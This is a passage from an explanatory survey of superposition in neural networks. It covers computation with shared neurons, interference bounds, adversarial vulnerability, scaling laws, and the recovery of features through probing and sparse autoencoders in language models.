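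They then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. When the features were common, each neuron again represented a single feature. When they were rare enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons and computed their absolute values approximately. Comparing losses at different sparsities doesn't show how much the network gained from sharing neurons between features, because changing the sparsity also changes how hard the task is.

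At intermediate sparsity, many neurons represented one feature, while a few represented a large number. Neurons that represented the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many neurons had one large weight and one or more smaller ones, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from one feature, and the others appeared only at lower activations. The Pythia neuron that responds to "for example" behaves similarly, with other inputs accounting for most of its weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues consider such resemblances only suggestive.

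### Sharing a neuron unequally

In one of these networks, two features, A and B, share a neuron but have very different weights. The neuron's input weights are 2 for A and −1/2 for B, so its activation is ReLU(2a − b/2), where a and b are the features' values. Its output weights are 1/2 for A and 2 for B. It handles the positive values of A and the negative values of B, and other neurons handle the rest.

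Either feature gets the right output when it is active alone, but the interference is lopsided:

- If a = 1 and b = 0, the activation is 2. The output for A receives 1, which is correct, but the output for B receives 4 instead of 0.
- If a = 0 and b = −1, the activation is 1/2. The output for B receives 1, which is correct, and the output for A receives 1/4 instead of 0.

With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, each feature would add 1 to the other's output. The unequal weights reduce the error for A to 1/4 and increase the error for B to 4.

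A second neuron removes the large error. It activates when A is positive and has a strong negative weight to the output for B. Suppose it contributes −5 when a = 1. The total for B is then 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into zero. With these numbers, the output for B is zero whenever a = 1, even if B is active too. This error is serious when it happens, but sparse features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues found two instances of this arrangement in the network they examined.

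### Many pairs on shared neurons

An absolute value depends on only one feature. Combining features is more demanding, because n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For features that are either present (1) or absent (0), a single neuron can detect whether both members of a pair are present, which is the logical operation AND:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The readout for six features in four neurons used the same formula. With one neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

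*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer neurons can be enough if only a few features are present at a time. Each neuron has a weight of 1 for a random selection of features, a weight of 0 for the others and a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its features are present. A readout detects whether two particular features are both present by averaging the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

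Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature has a 10 percent chance of being connected to any given neuron. Two features then have about 100 neurons in common. If three features are present, the readout for a pair has these average values:

| Features present | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair and one other | 1.1 | 1 |
| One member and two others | 0.2 | 0 |
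| Three others | 0.03 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the typical cases. Each neuron is connected to about 100 features, so it contributes to the readouts for nearly 5,000 pairs of features.

Adding more features would not change these averages, which depend only on how many features are active. But it would create more chances for the neurons for one pair to also be connected to another active feature. The layer therefore has to become wider as n grows, but only slowly. For a fixed limit on the number of active features, Hänni and colleagues proved that a width of about log⁸ n / ε² is enough to keep every reading within ε of the correct answer. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width is about √n / ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

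These formulas describe growth for very large n and give poor estimates of actual sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 25 billion for a million features. For 1,000 features it is about 97 million, far more than the 499,500 neurons needed to give each pair of features its own neuron.

Small errors in one layer of a deep network can also grow in the next. To correct them, Hänni and colleagues proposed alternating the AND layers with layers that push each feature's value back toward 0 or 1. They argue that if at most k of the n features are active at every stage, a network of width about n^(2/3) × k², ignoring logarithmic factors, can then carry out many successive steps on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. They cite weak evidence of such error correction in GPT-2 small, where slight changes to the activations hardly affect the output.

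Even without training, a sufficiently wide layer makes the AND of any two features readable. In a layer with random weights, two features have weights of the same sign on about half the neurons and of opposite signs on the rest. When both features are present, their contributions add up in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the first group is more active on average, and the AND can be read from the difference. Being able to read "Korean and HTML" from a layer is therefore weak evidence that the network learned this combination or uses it.

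### Why computing takes more width than storing

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, separate the width needed to store the inputs from the number of neurons that compute with them. In their model, each pair of features has its own neuron to compute its AND, and all these neurons read from one stored code with random feature directions. If 10 out of a million features are present, their formulas give a code width of only about 1,400 for a high chance that every AND is correct.

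A slightly larger width, about 1,500, brings the average number of wrong answers close to zero. This requirement is stricter because the neurons share inputs, so one rare failure can produce many wrong answers at once. Both widths assume a well-chosen threshold. If the threshold is halfway between the totals for one and two present features, the widths rise to about 2,200 and 2,600. The best threshold is higher because pairs with one feature present far outnumber pairs with both.

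That arrangement makes the stored code narrower but doesn't reduce the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how few neurons are enough when the inputs, the neurons' computation and the outputs are all in superposition. They considered a network whose weights can be set to compute any list of ANDs.

Their lower limit comes from a counting argument. A set of q ANDs can be listed in q! orders, and the weights need about q log q bits to specify which list the network computes. A layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² weights, so if the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are fixed, m must grow at least as fast as √(q log q).

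Storing features, by contrast, requires a width that grows only with the logarithm of their number. For at most two active features, the earlier formula for reading every combination with a linear map can be compared with the counting limit, here for one layer with 8-bit weights:

| Features | Width sufficient for storing | Minimum width for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,500 |
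| 1 billion | 1,500 | 60,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1,900 | 2.2 million |

The gap is small for a million features and enormous for a trillion. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of weights in a network is a good guide to how many features it can compute.

They also designed a network that nearly reaches the limit. It computes any list of q ANDs without error, using about √q × log q neurons and a fixed number of layers. In the simplest case, the network assigns each AND its own random set of neurons and sends both of the AND's inputs to that set. The design assumes at most two inputs are active at once. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the required width by about k × 2ᵏ × log n. For k = 10, k × 2ᵏ alone is about 10,000.

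The lower limit holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is below half. It is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. It doesn't apply to a network built for one particular task, so the smaller network widths in Hänni and colleagues' work don't contradict it. Their network always computes the same complete set of pairs, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The more arbitrary the combinations a language model has to learn, the more closely the limit applies to it.

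### What training finds

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 features, usually with 1,000 neurons and three features present at a time. The trained networks used a different solution from the one Hänni and colleagues designed on paper. Every neuron had a substantial weight for every feature, instead of connecting to a small selection of them. About three quarters of these weights were close to 0.1 and the rest close to −0.25.

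For any two features, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features present, their activations are:

| Features present | Both weights positive | First positive, second negative | First negative, second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
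| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives the AND, which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Other active features add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it. Newgas argues, using approximations, that this method is more accurate than the sparse design when few features are active, because every neuron helps to compute every pair. With ten or more features present, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding 0.4 for each member of the pair that was present.

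Newgas had weighted the loss so that pairs with both features present counted as much in total as the far more numerous pairs with one or neither. The choice of loss was also decisive in a dispute over whether a network had learned to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained the network to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. If each neuron handles one feature, the network's 50 neurons can compute the ReLU exactly for 50 features and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this approach gives, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than one would expect from superposition, and called it "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

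*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to how the network carried its inputs. The network stored the 100 features along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and read them back along the same directions. Because the directions overlapped slightly, each feature came back mixed with small amounts of the others. The neurons could reduce the loss by correcting this mixture, which is a different task from computing ReLUs. In effect, they had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small mixing weights.

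When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared for sparse inputs. The loss was about 0.083 per active feature, as expected if the network ignored half the features. For an ignored feature with a value between −1 and 1, the average squared error is 1/6, and averaging this with zero for the other half gives 1/12. Increasing the mixing weights from zero lowered the loss up to a point. When a network trained with mixing was trained further without it, the loss immediately returned to the higher level. Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single training runs. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the trained network works, but the mixing accounts for its advantage.

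Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote both papers, then helped find a version that does seem to share its neurons. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the source of the mixing and trained 50 neurons to compute ReLU(x) for 100 features, with two active on average. The network still computed half of the features and ignored the rest when the loss was the squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when the loss was the fourth power of the error.

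The fourth power penalizes large errors much more than small ones. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under squared error, and as much as 10,000 under the fourth power. Ignoring a feature causes large errors, while sharing neurons mostly causes small ones. Every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly over the features.

In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature had large positive weights to five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. This is a larger version of the code in which each of six features used two of four neurons. To test this code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons used by another. In every case, the second feature's output was the strongest, so the set of neurons identifies the feature.

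They also built networks from codes of their own, with only three adjustable numbers for the weights. The best of these had a loss 12 percent above that of the trained network, whereas computing half the features and ignoring the rest gave a loss 28 times as high. The best codes kept the overlap between features small, but it made little difference which features shared a neuron, as expected when all the features are independent and equally important. Even the trained network's outputs were only about 81 percent of the correct values, which reduced the interference with inactive features.

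In the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues, features shared neurons under squared error, so sharing doesn't always require a different loss. One likely reason for the difference is that those networks had a ReLU at the output to remove negative interference, while the network with 50 neurons did not. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, also found sparse binary codes in a small ReLU network trained to identify which of its inputs were active. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a larger version of their own network, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. The error was again spread over all the features, but they did not check whether this network used the same kind of code.

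## Interference and what it costs

Whether a layer stores features or computes with them, a later layer has to read features whose directions overlap. If it reads feature i along a direction vᵢ, the reading is

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ(vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ,

where h is the list of activations, fᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal. The sum is the cross-talk, which is the interference in this reading.

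In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues that only stored features, the readout direction vᵢ was the same as the feature direction wᵢ, but the two can differ. If Korean text has the direction (1, 0) and HTML has (0.6, 0.8), reading Korean along (1, 0) also picks up 0.6 of HTML. Reading it along (1, −0.75) removes this cross-talk, giving 1 for Korean and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for HTML. This stops working with a third feature in the plane, because vᵢ would have to be at right angles to both of the others, which is impossible unless those two lie on the same line.

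### False reports and distorted values

Cross-talk can make an inactive feature read as present (a false report) or an active feature read too high or too low (a distorted value). A ReLU affects these two errors very differently.

Suppose features A, B and C share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If each active feature has the value 1, the readings are:

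| Active features | Before the ReLU (A, B, C) | After the ReLU (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The cross-talk on inactive features is negative, so the ReLU removes it. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so it doesn't correct A and B in the second row, which both read as half their true value. In the third row, the activations are zero, as they would be on an empty input. Shi and colleagues point out that no readout can distinguish the two inputs.

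Positive cross-talk on an inactive feature is harder to remove. A negative bias, like the one in the pentagon, removes it when it is small but not when it is large.

A ReLU and a bias therefore help mainly with false reports. A readout this simple cannot correct distorted values, but these are rare because they require two features to be active at once, whereas a single active feature is enough to cause a false report. For example, suppose a feature overlaps with four others and each of the five is active independently with p = 0.01. The feature is inactive while at least one of the others is active on 3.9 percent of inputs, and it is active together with at least one of them on only 0.04 percent. With p = 0.001, the figures fall to 0.4 and 0.0004 percent.

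Distorted values look less negligible if we count only the inputs on which the feature is active. At p = 0.01, interference affects 3.9 percent of the readings on those inputs.

### The least possible overlap

How much overlap is unavoidable? For n directions of length one in m dimensions, with n at least m, the squared dot products between different directions add up to at least

n(n − m)/m,

counting each pair twice, once from each side.

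The earlier limit on capacity gives a short proof. Let Tᵢ be the sum of the squared dot products of direction i with all n directions, including itself.

1. For directions of length one, the capacity of feature i is 1/Tᵢ.
2. Capacities add up to at most m, so the average of 1/Tᵢ is at most m/n.
3. The average of any positive numbers is at least 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. The average of Tᵢ is therefore at least n/m, and the total is at least n²/m.
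4. Each direction's dot product with itself contributes 1 to this total. Subtracting these n ones leaves n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

For five directions in a plane, the formula gives a minimum of 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. A regular pentagon reaches this minimum. Each direction has a dot product of 0.309 with two others and −0.809 with the remaining two, so the squares add up to 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5 per direction, or 7.5 for all five. If four of the directions instead form two opposite pairs at right angles, and the fifth lies halfway between two neighboring directions, the total is 8.

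Shi and colleagues trace this bound to work on signals that Welch published in 1974, long before the study of superposition. They also use it to derive the minimum error of a linear readout when the features are uncorrelated, average zero and have equal variance. If the network reads each feature along its own direction, the total squared error is at least n(n − m)/m times the variance of one feature. With the best possible readout directions, the minimum falls to n − m times the variance. For the pentagon, this lowers the error from 7.5 to 3 times the variance. But the best readout multiplies every reading by 0.4, which reduces cross-talk but also makes the reading of every active feature much too low.

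Total overlap is a sum of squares, so two arrangements can have the same total but produce very different errors because their overlaps differ in sign. For four directions in a plane, the minimum total is 4. Two perpendicular pairs reach it whether the directions within each pair are opposite or identical. If they are opposite, a ReLU makes every reading exact when only one feature is active. If they are identical, every active feature also makes its partner read as fully present.

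### Why rarity doesn't reduce the overlap

Neither the formula nor its proof contains p, so if the same features become a hundred times rarer, their directions must still overlap by at least the same amount. However, more of the terms in the cross-talk will be zero.

Consider a hypothetical layer with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions. The smallest possible average for the squared dot product of two different directions is 0.0017, so a typical overlap is about 0.04. If every active feature has the value 1 and the overlaps are as often positive as negative, the typical size of the cross-talk in one reading is:

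| Other active features | Typical cross-talk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 4,095 | 2.6 |

The directions are the same in every row. When ten other features are active, the cross-talk is small compared with a signal of 1, but when all the other features are active, it obscures the signal.

Training can barely reduce the total interference in such a layer, because random directions already have an average squared dot product of 1/512, or 0.0020, only slightly above the minimum. A network can gain more by placing its features so that the overlaps do little harm, for instance by giving opposite directions to features that never occur together.

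Trained toy networks represent more features when those features are rarer, which increases the total overlap. When a network with 30 dimensions goes from representing 30 features to representing 60 in opposite pairs, the minimum total overlap rises from 0 to 60. The network's loss can still fall because the new overlaps rarely cause errors.

### Inputs that someone chooses

All of this assumes that features are active together by chance. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, although a person would see no relevant difference. The person altering it can look for combinations of features that rarely occur by chance.

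Elhage and colleagues use the weights from input to output to explain the connection. Without superposition, the output for a feature depends only on that feature, but with superposition it also depends slightly on many others, so small changes to all of them can add up to a large error.

To test this, they looked for the most damaging changes to the inputs of their toy networks, limiting each change to 10 percent of an average input's length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as features began to share dimensions, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since convincing explanations exist that don't involve it.

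Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a different method of finding the changes. Vulnerability again increased with superposition, but dropped noticeably when the features formed opposite pairs, possibly because a feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so fewer small errors can add up. The number of features per dimension therefore does not fully predict vulnerability.

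Making features rarer also changes the networks' test inputs, which complicates these comparisons. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) instead varied the number of features and dimensions. Its toy classifier receives evidence for n classes, compresses it into m dimensions and must identify the class with the most evidence. The correct answer can be computed from the input by simple addition, so the researchers could check that an alteration made the network answer incorrectly without changing the correct answer.

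When m equaled n, the classes had perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. The next table gives the percentage of altered inputs that networks classified correctly, for alterations of a fixed size:

| Dimensions (m) | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

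Ordinary mistakes also lower these figures, which is one reason they can be below 100 even with one class per dimension. Accuracy falls steeply along each row, where width is fixed and only the crowding changes. At equal crowding, the wider network did better in every column except the first.

Two further results make it more likely that overlap itself is responsible. Alterations predicted from the class directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the effective ones found by a search. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, alterations that confused the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

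The same geometry may explain why an altered input that fools one network often fools another. In the toy classifier, when the evidence for different classes was independent, 5 percent of the alterations that fooled one network also fooled another trained separately. When correlations in the data led every network to arrange the classes in nearly the same way, 98 percent did.

The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an alteration would affect classes it was not aimed at. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

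This shows that alterations follow the overlaps when dimensions are scarce. It does not show that overlap is why ordinary classifiers are vulnerable. The network with two dimensions was also a poor classifier, at 59 percent accuracy compared with 89 percent for the one with ten. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

### Training against altered inputs

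If superposition makes networks vulnerable, making them robust should reduce superposition. The usual method is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on altered inputs as well as normal ones. Elhage and colleagues briefly tested this and found that it reduced superposition in their toy networks. To eliminate superposition, however, they needed alterations 80 percent as large as the input, which they considered unreasonable.

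Gorton and Lewis found the same effect with much smaller alterations. At each level of sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. The resulting networks were often more robust than we would expect from this number, which again suggests that the features' arrangement matters as well as how much they overlap.

Gorton and Lewis then tested versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist alterations of different sizes. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its layers and compared how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the layers' activity. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. Another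 possible explanation is that activity in robust networks varies along fewer dimensions, which would also make it easier to rebuild.

They acknowledge that they could not run the stronger test of changing the amount of superposition in a real network and seeing whether its robustness changes.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop features that are easy to disturb, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, adversarially trained networks dropped more features at all four sparsity levels tested (0.78 to 0.90).

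Elimadi also built a dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. At the two highest levels, normal training dropped none.

The match is perfect, but the dataset makes it rather easy to achieve. The strong features had values of roughly 5 to 6 when active, while the weak ones never exceeded 0.2. Each alteration had a size of about 1, a tenth of the length of an average input. An alteration could therefore outweigh any weak feature several times over, so there was little benefit in keeping the weak features. The effect also appeared only at intermediate sparsities. At 0.7 and below, both kinds of training dropped most features, and at 0.98 and above, neither dropped any.

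Other results contradict the simple prediction. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the activity of a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference. If the estimate exceeds the actual number of neurons, the layer is in superposition. By this measure, adversarial training reduced the number of features when the task was hard relative to the network's capacity, but increased it when the task was easy.

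These findings may not conflict. The toy networks had five times as many features as dimensions, so they were short of capacity, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* also finds a reduction in that situation. A network with spare capacity might respond to altered inputs by adding features instead of dropping them. Either way, adversarial training does not reliably remove superposition.

### A proposed link to scaling laws

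Interference may also help explain why larger language models perform better. Their loss falls roughly as a fixed power of their size, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that part of this pattern comes from the geometry of overlapping directions.

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap between features is at least about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Squared error depends on squared interference, so if a network represents all of its features and interference causes most of its loss, doubling m should halve that loss.

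If a network instead drops features, its loss should come from the features it doesn't represent, and how fast the loss falls with width m depends on how common those features are. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2. For a very long list of features, the loss then falls only as about 1/m^0.2, so doubling the width lowers it by about 13 percent.

Liu and colleagues tested both predictions in a version of the 2022 toy model with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay. Positive weight decay shrank the weights and made the network drop features, while negative weight decay pushed every feature direction toward a length of one. With strong superposition, the loss fell as 1/m raised to a power between 0.89 and 1.01 for three quite different frequency patterns. With weak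 superposition, the loss followed the total frequency of the dropped features.

The loss fell faster than the usual 1/m when a few features were far more common than the rest, apparently because the network gave the common features extra room.

The number of active features hardly affected the exponent. The loss was roughly proportional to this number, as expected if making features rarer reduces how often their overlap raises the loss but doesn't change the overlap itself.

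In the image classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, however, more weight decay squeezed the activity into fewer dimensions and strengthened the effects of overlap. The results probably differ because the toy model can drop rare features, while a classifier still has to tell all its classes apart.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of real language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the corresponding row of the output matrix as its direction. This matrix converts the model's final activity into a score for every possible next token. The models have tens of thousands of tokens or more but at most several thousand dimensions, so the directions must overlap.

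The average squared overlap roughly followed 1/m, although the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line to them. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which weakens the support this result provides.

They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

loss = C/m^a + a constant,

with the same C and a for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The constant stands for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, such as the inherent unpredictability of language. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. At this value, doubling the width removes 47 percent of the loss that depends on size, compared with 50 percent if the exponent were exactly 1.

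The fit shows how loss varies with width, but it can't show that interference is the cause. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues did not separate the loss due to overlapping directions from the loss due to the layers that process the text. They argue that the two parts should be similar in size in well-proportioned models, so the total would fall at about the same rate, but they measured neither.

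Tokens are also only a language model's simplest features, and the output matrix has no neurons. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the matching exponent as a reason for further tests. The obvious test is to vary the interference in a language model of fixed size and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

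## The search for shared features in trained language models

Tokens are convenient features to study because a model's vocabulary is a known list. Researchers have no such list for the other things a language model represents, so they have to find those features while testing the theory of sharing.

If rare features share neurons, each rare feature should spread over many neurons, and its direction should have a clearer meaning than any of those neurons. A layer with m neurons should also contain more than m recoverable features. This last prediction is the crucial one, because the first two could hold without superposition. A layer with only m features can also have widely spread features and polysemantic neurons if the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes.

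### Probing for features chosen in advance

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for over 100 features in seven Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They took texts labeled for some property, such as being in French, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a layer's activations. Each probe was sparse, meaning it could use at most k neurons, with k between 1 and 256.

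Changing k, the number of neurons used to predict the label, shows how widely a layer spreads a feature. If a single neuron predicts the label well, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature. If one neuron predicts it badly but ten together predict it well, the feature may share neurons with other features.

However, the second pattern can arise without sharing. For example, a model might have separate neurons for soccer players, baseball players and so on, and a probe for athletes would need all of them. Gurnee and colleagues could recognize such cases because only one of these neurons is active for each athlete. Cases where a model combines neurons for simpler features are harder to rule out. A model could represent living female soccer players with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A probe would then need all three, even if each had a single meaning.

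### Three neurons for "social security"

The best evidence of sharing came from 21 compound words whose parts mean something different on their own, such as "social security" and "prime factors". A model receives each compound as two tokens and has to detect that they belong together.

For each compound, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from other pairs containing one of the two words. But on a wider range of text, these neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. Looking only at the examples that activated each neuron most would have hidden this. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" among many other things, but 16 of its 20 most activating examples in ten billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

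Adding the activations of several such neurons can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 for "social security" and up to 3 for various other sequences, but no other sequence activates more than one of them. No single neuron can identify "social security", because some other sequences activate it more strongly. But the three activations add up to 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for any other sequence, so their sum can identify it.

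Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose sum separated "social security" from nearly all the other token combinations in the data. Only one two-word sequence can end at any given position in a text, so features for these sequences never occur together, which makes them well suited to sharing neurons.

The weights also gave some evidence of overlapping features. In the toy networks, such features could have long directions and negative biases, as in the pentagon. In the Pythia models, neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers combined large input weights with negative biases much more than later neurons did. This evidence is indirect, since a neuron that represents only one rare feature might also need a negative bias to stay inactive most of the time.

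### A neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues expected properties of a whole passage, such as its language, to have dedicated neurons. These properties affect the prediction of many tokens, so interference with them would make many predictions worse. The probes found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that were active almost only in French text, in code written in Go, or in patent documents.

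Fixing a French neuron's activation at zero showed how much each model relied on that neuron. In the 70-million-parameter model, this raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one, so other neurons may serve much of the same function.

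It is hard to prove that a neuron like this is monosemantic. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, which makes sense but doesn't exactly fit the label "French text". It could also respond to something else so rare that no sample of text includes it.

The contrast between French and "social security" fits the toy networks, where important features got their own neurons and less important ones shared neurons. But probing can't show that a layer has more features than neurons, because researchers must name each feature beforehand, and 100 features are far fewer than the neurons in a layer.

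### Learning the list of directions

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from a layer's activity without any labels. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it first calculates a value for each direction i on its list:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activity as a sum of directions:

ĥ = b + f̂₁d₁ + f̂₂d₂ + …

Here h is the layer's list of activations, dᵢ is a learned direction, eᵢ contains the weights used to compute its value f̂ᵢ, and b and cᵢ are biases. Training reduces the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f̂ᵢ.

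The penalty can make the learned directions match the features. In the earlier example, a Korean web page gave h = (2.6, 0.8), with Korean along (1, 0) and HTML along (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild h exactly from either the two feature directions or the two neuron axes. With the feature directions it uses the values 2 and 1, which sum to 3, and with the neuron axes it uses 2.6 and 0.8, which sum to 3.4. The feature directions therefore incur a smaller penalty.

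Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders, each with between 512 and 131,072 directions, on eight billion samples of activity from their layer of 512 neurons. They chose this simple method partly because a more powerful one might find features that the language model could not access.

Of the 4,096 directions in the list studied most closely, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million. That leaves 3,636, or about seven for every neuron.

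The blind human ratings had shown that these directions were much easier to interpret than neurons. In another test, a language model received only a description of when a unit is active and had to pick out the tokens that the unit makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for the directions and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### The Arabic-script feature

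Bricken and colleagues chose a few learned directions that were easy to check and examined them in detail. One responds to Arabic script, which a computer can recognize by its characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this direction is active.

The direction matches Arabic script more closely when it is more active. Arabic script accounts for 25 percent of the tokens on which the direction is barely active, but 98 percent of those on which its value is above 5. The weak activations on other tokens could mean that the learned direction is at a slight angle to the true feature and so picks up some neighboring features.

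The direction also misses some Arabic text. Its value had a correlation of 0.74 with a computed score for Arabic script over 40 million tokens. In a random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another learned direction was active on exactly those five. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the direction is usually active only on the second, while a different one is active on the first.

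The language model appears to use this direction. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted it from the layer's activity, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed a direction at a high value, the model wrote text that matched the direction's interpretation. These experiments are an independent check because the autoencoder learned only from the layer's activity, with no information about how that activity affected later predictions.

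The direction of the Arabic text feature has substantial weights on 27 neurons, and the feature can't be identified from any single one. The three largest weights by magnitude are negative, so Arabic text lowers the activity of those neurons.

To test whether the Arabic script feature was an accident of one training run, Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model on the same data from a different random start. An autoencoder trained on this model also learned a direction for Arabic script, and its values correlated at 0.91 with the original's. For directions that responded to DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, the correlations were 0.92, 0.92 and 0.85.

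Both models were trained on the same text, so these matches might reflect patterns in the data rather than anything the models had learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of the trained model and fitting another autoencoder. Many of the resulting directions responded to a single token, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for the others.

The Arabic-script feature is good evidence that a rare feature can spread over many neurons and still have a clear direction. By itself, it doesn't show that the layer has more than 512 features.

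### Longer lists in a larger model

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model then in commercial use. They trained three autoencoders and counted a direction as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Directions on the list | Share dead | Directions still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
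| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

One direction on the longest list responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts tended to get their own direction only on longer lists, as one would expect if the model represents many more features than the autoencoder has room for.

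The residual stream has no neurons in the strict sense, so these results concern superposition rather than polysemantic neurons. The autoencoders also left some of the activity unexplained, though each accounted for at least 65 percent of its variance.

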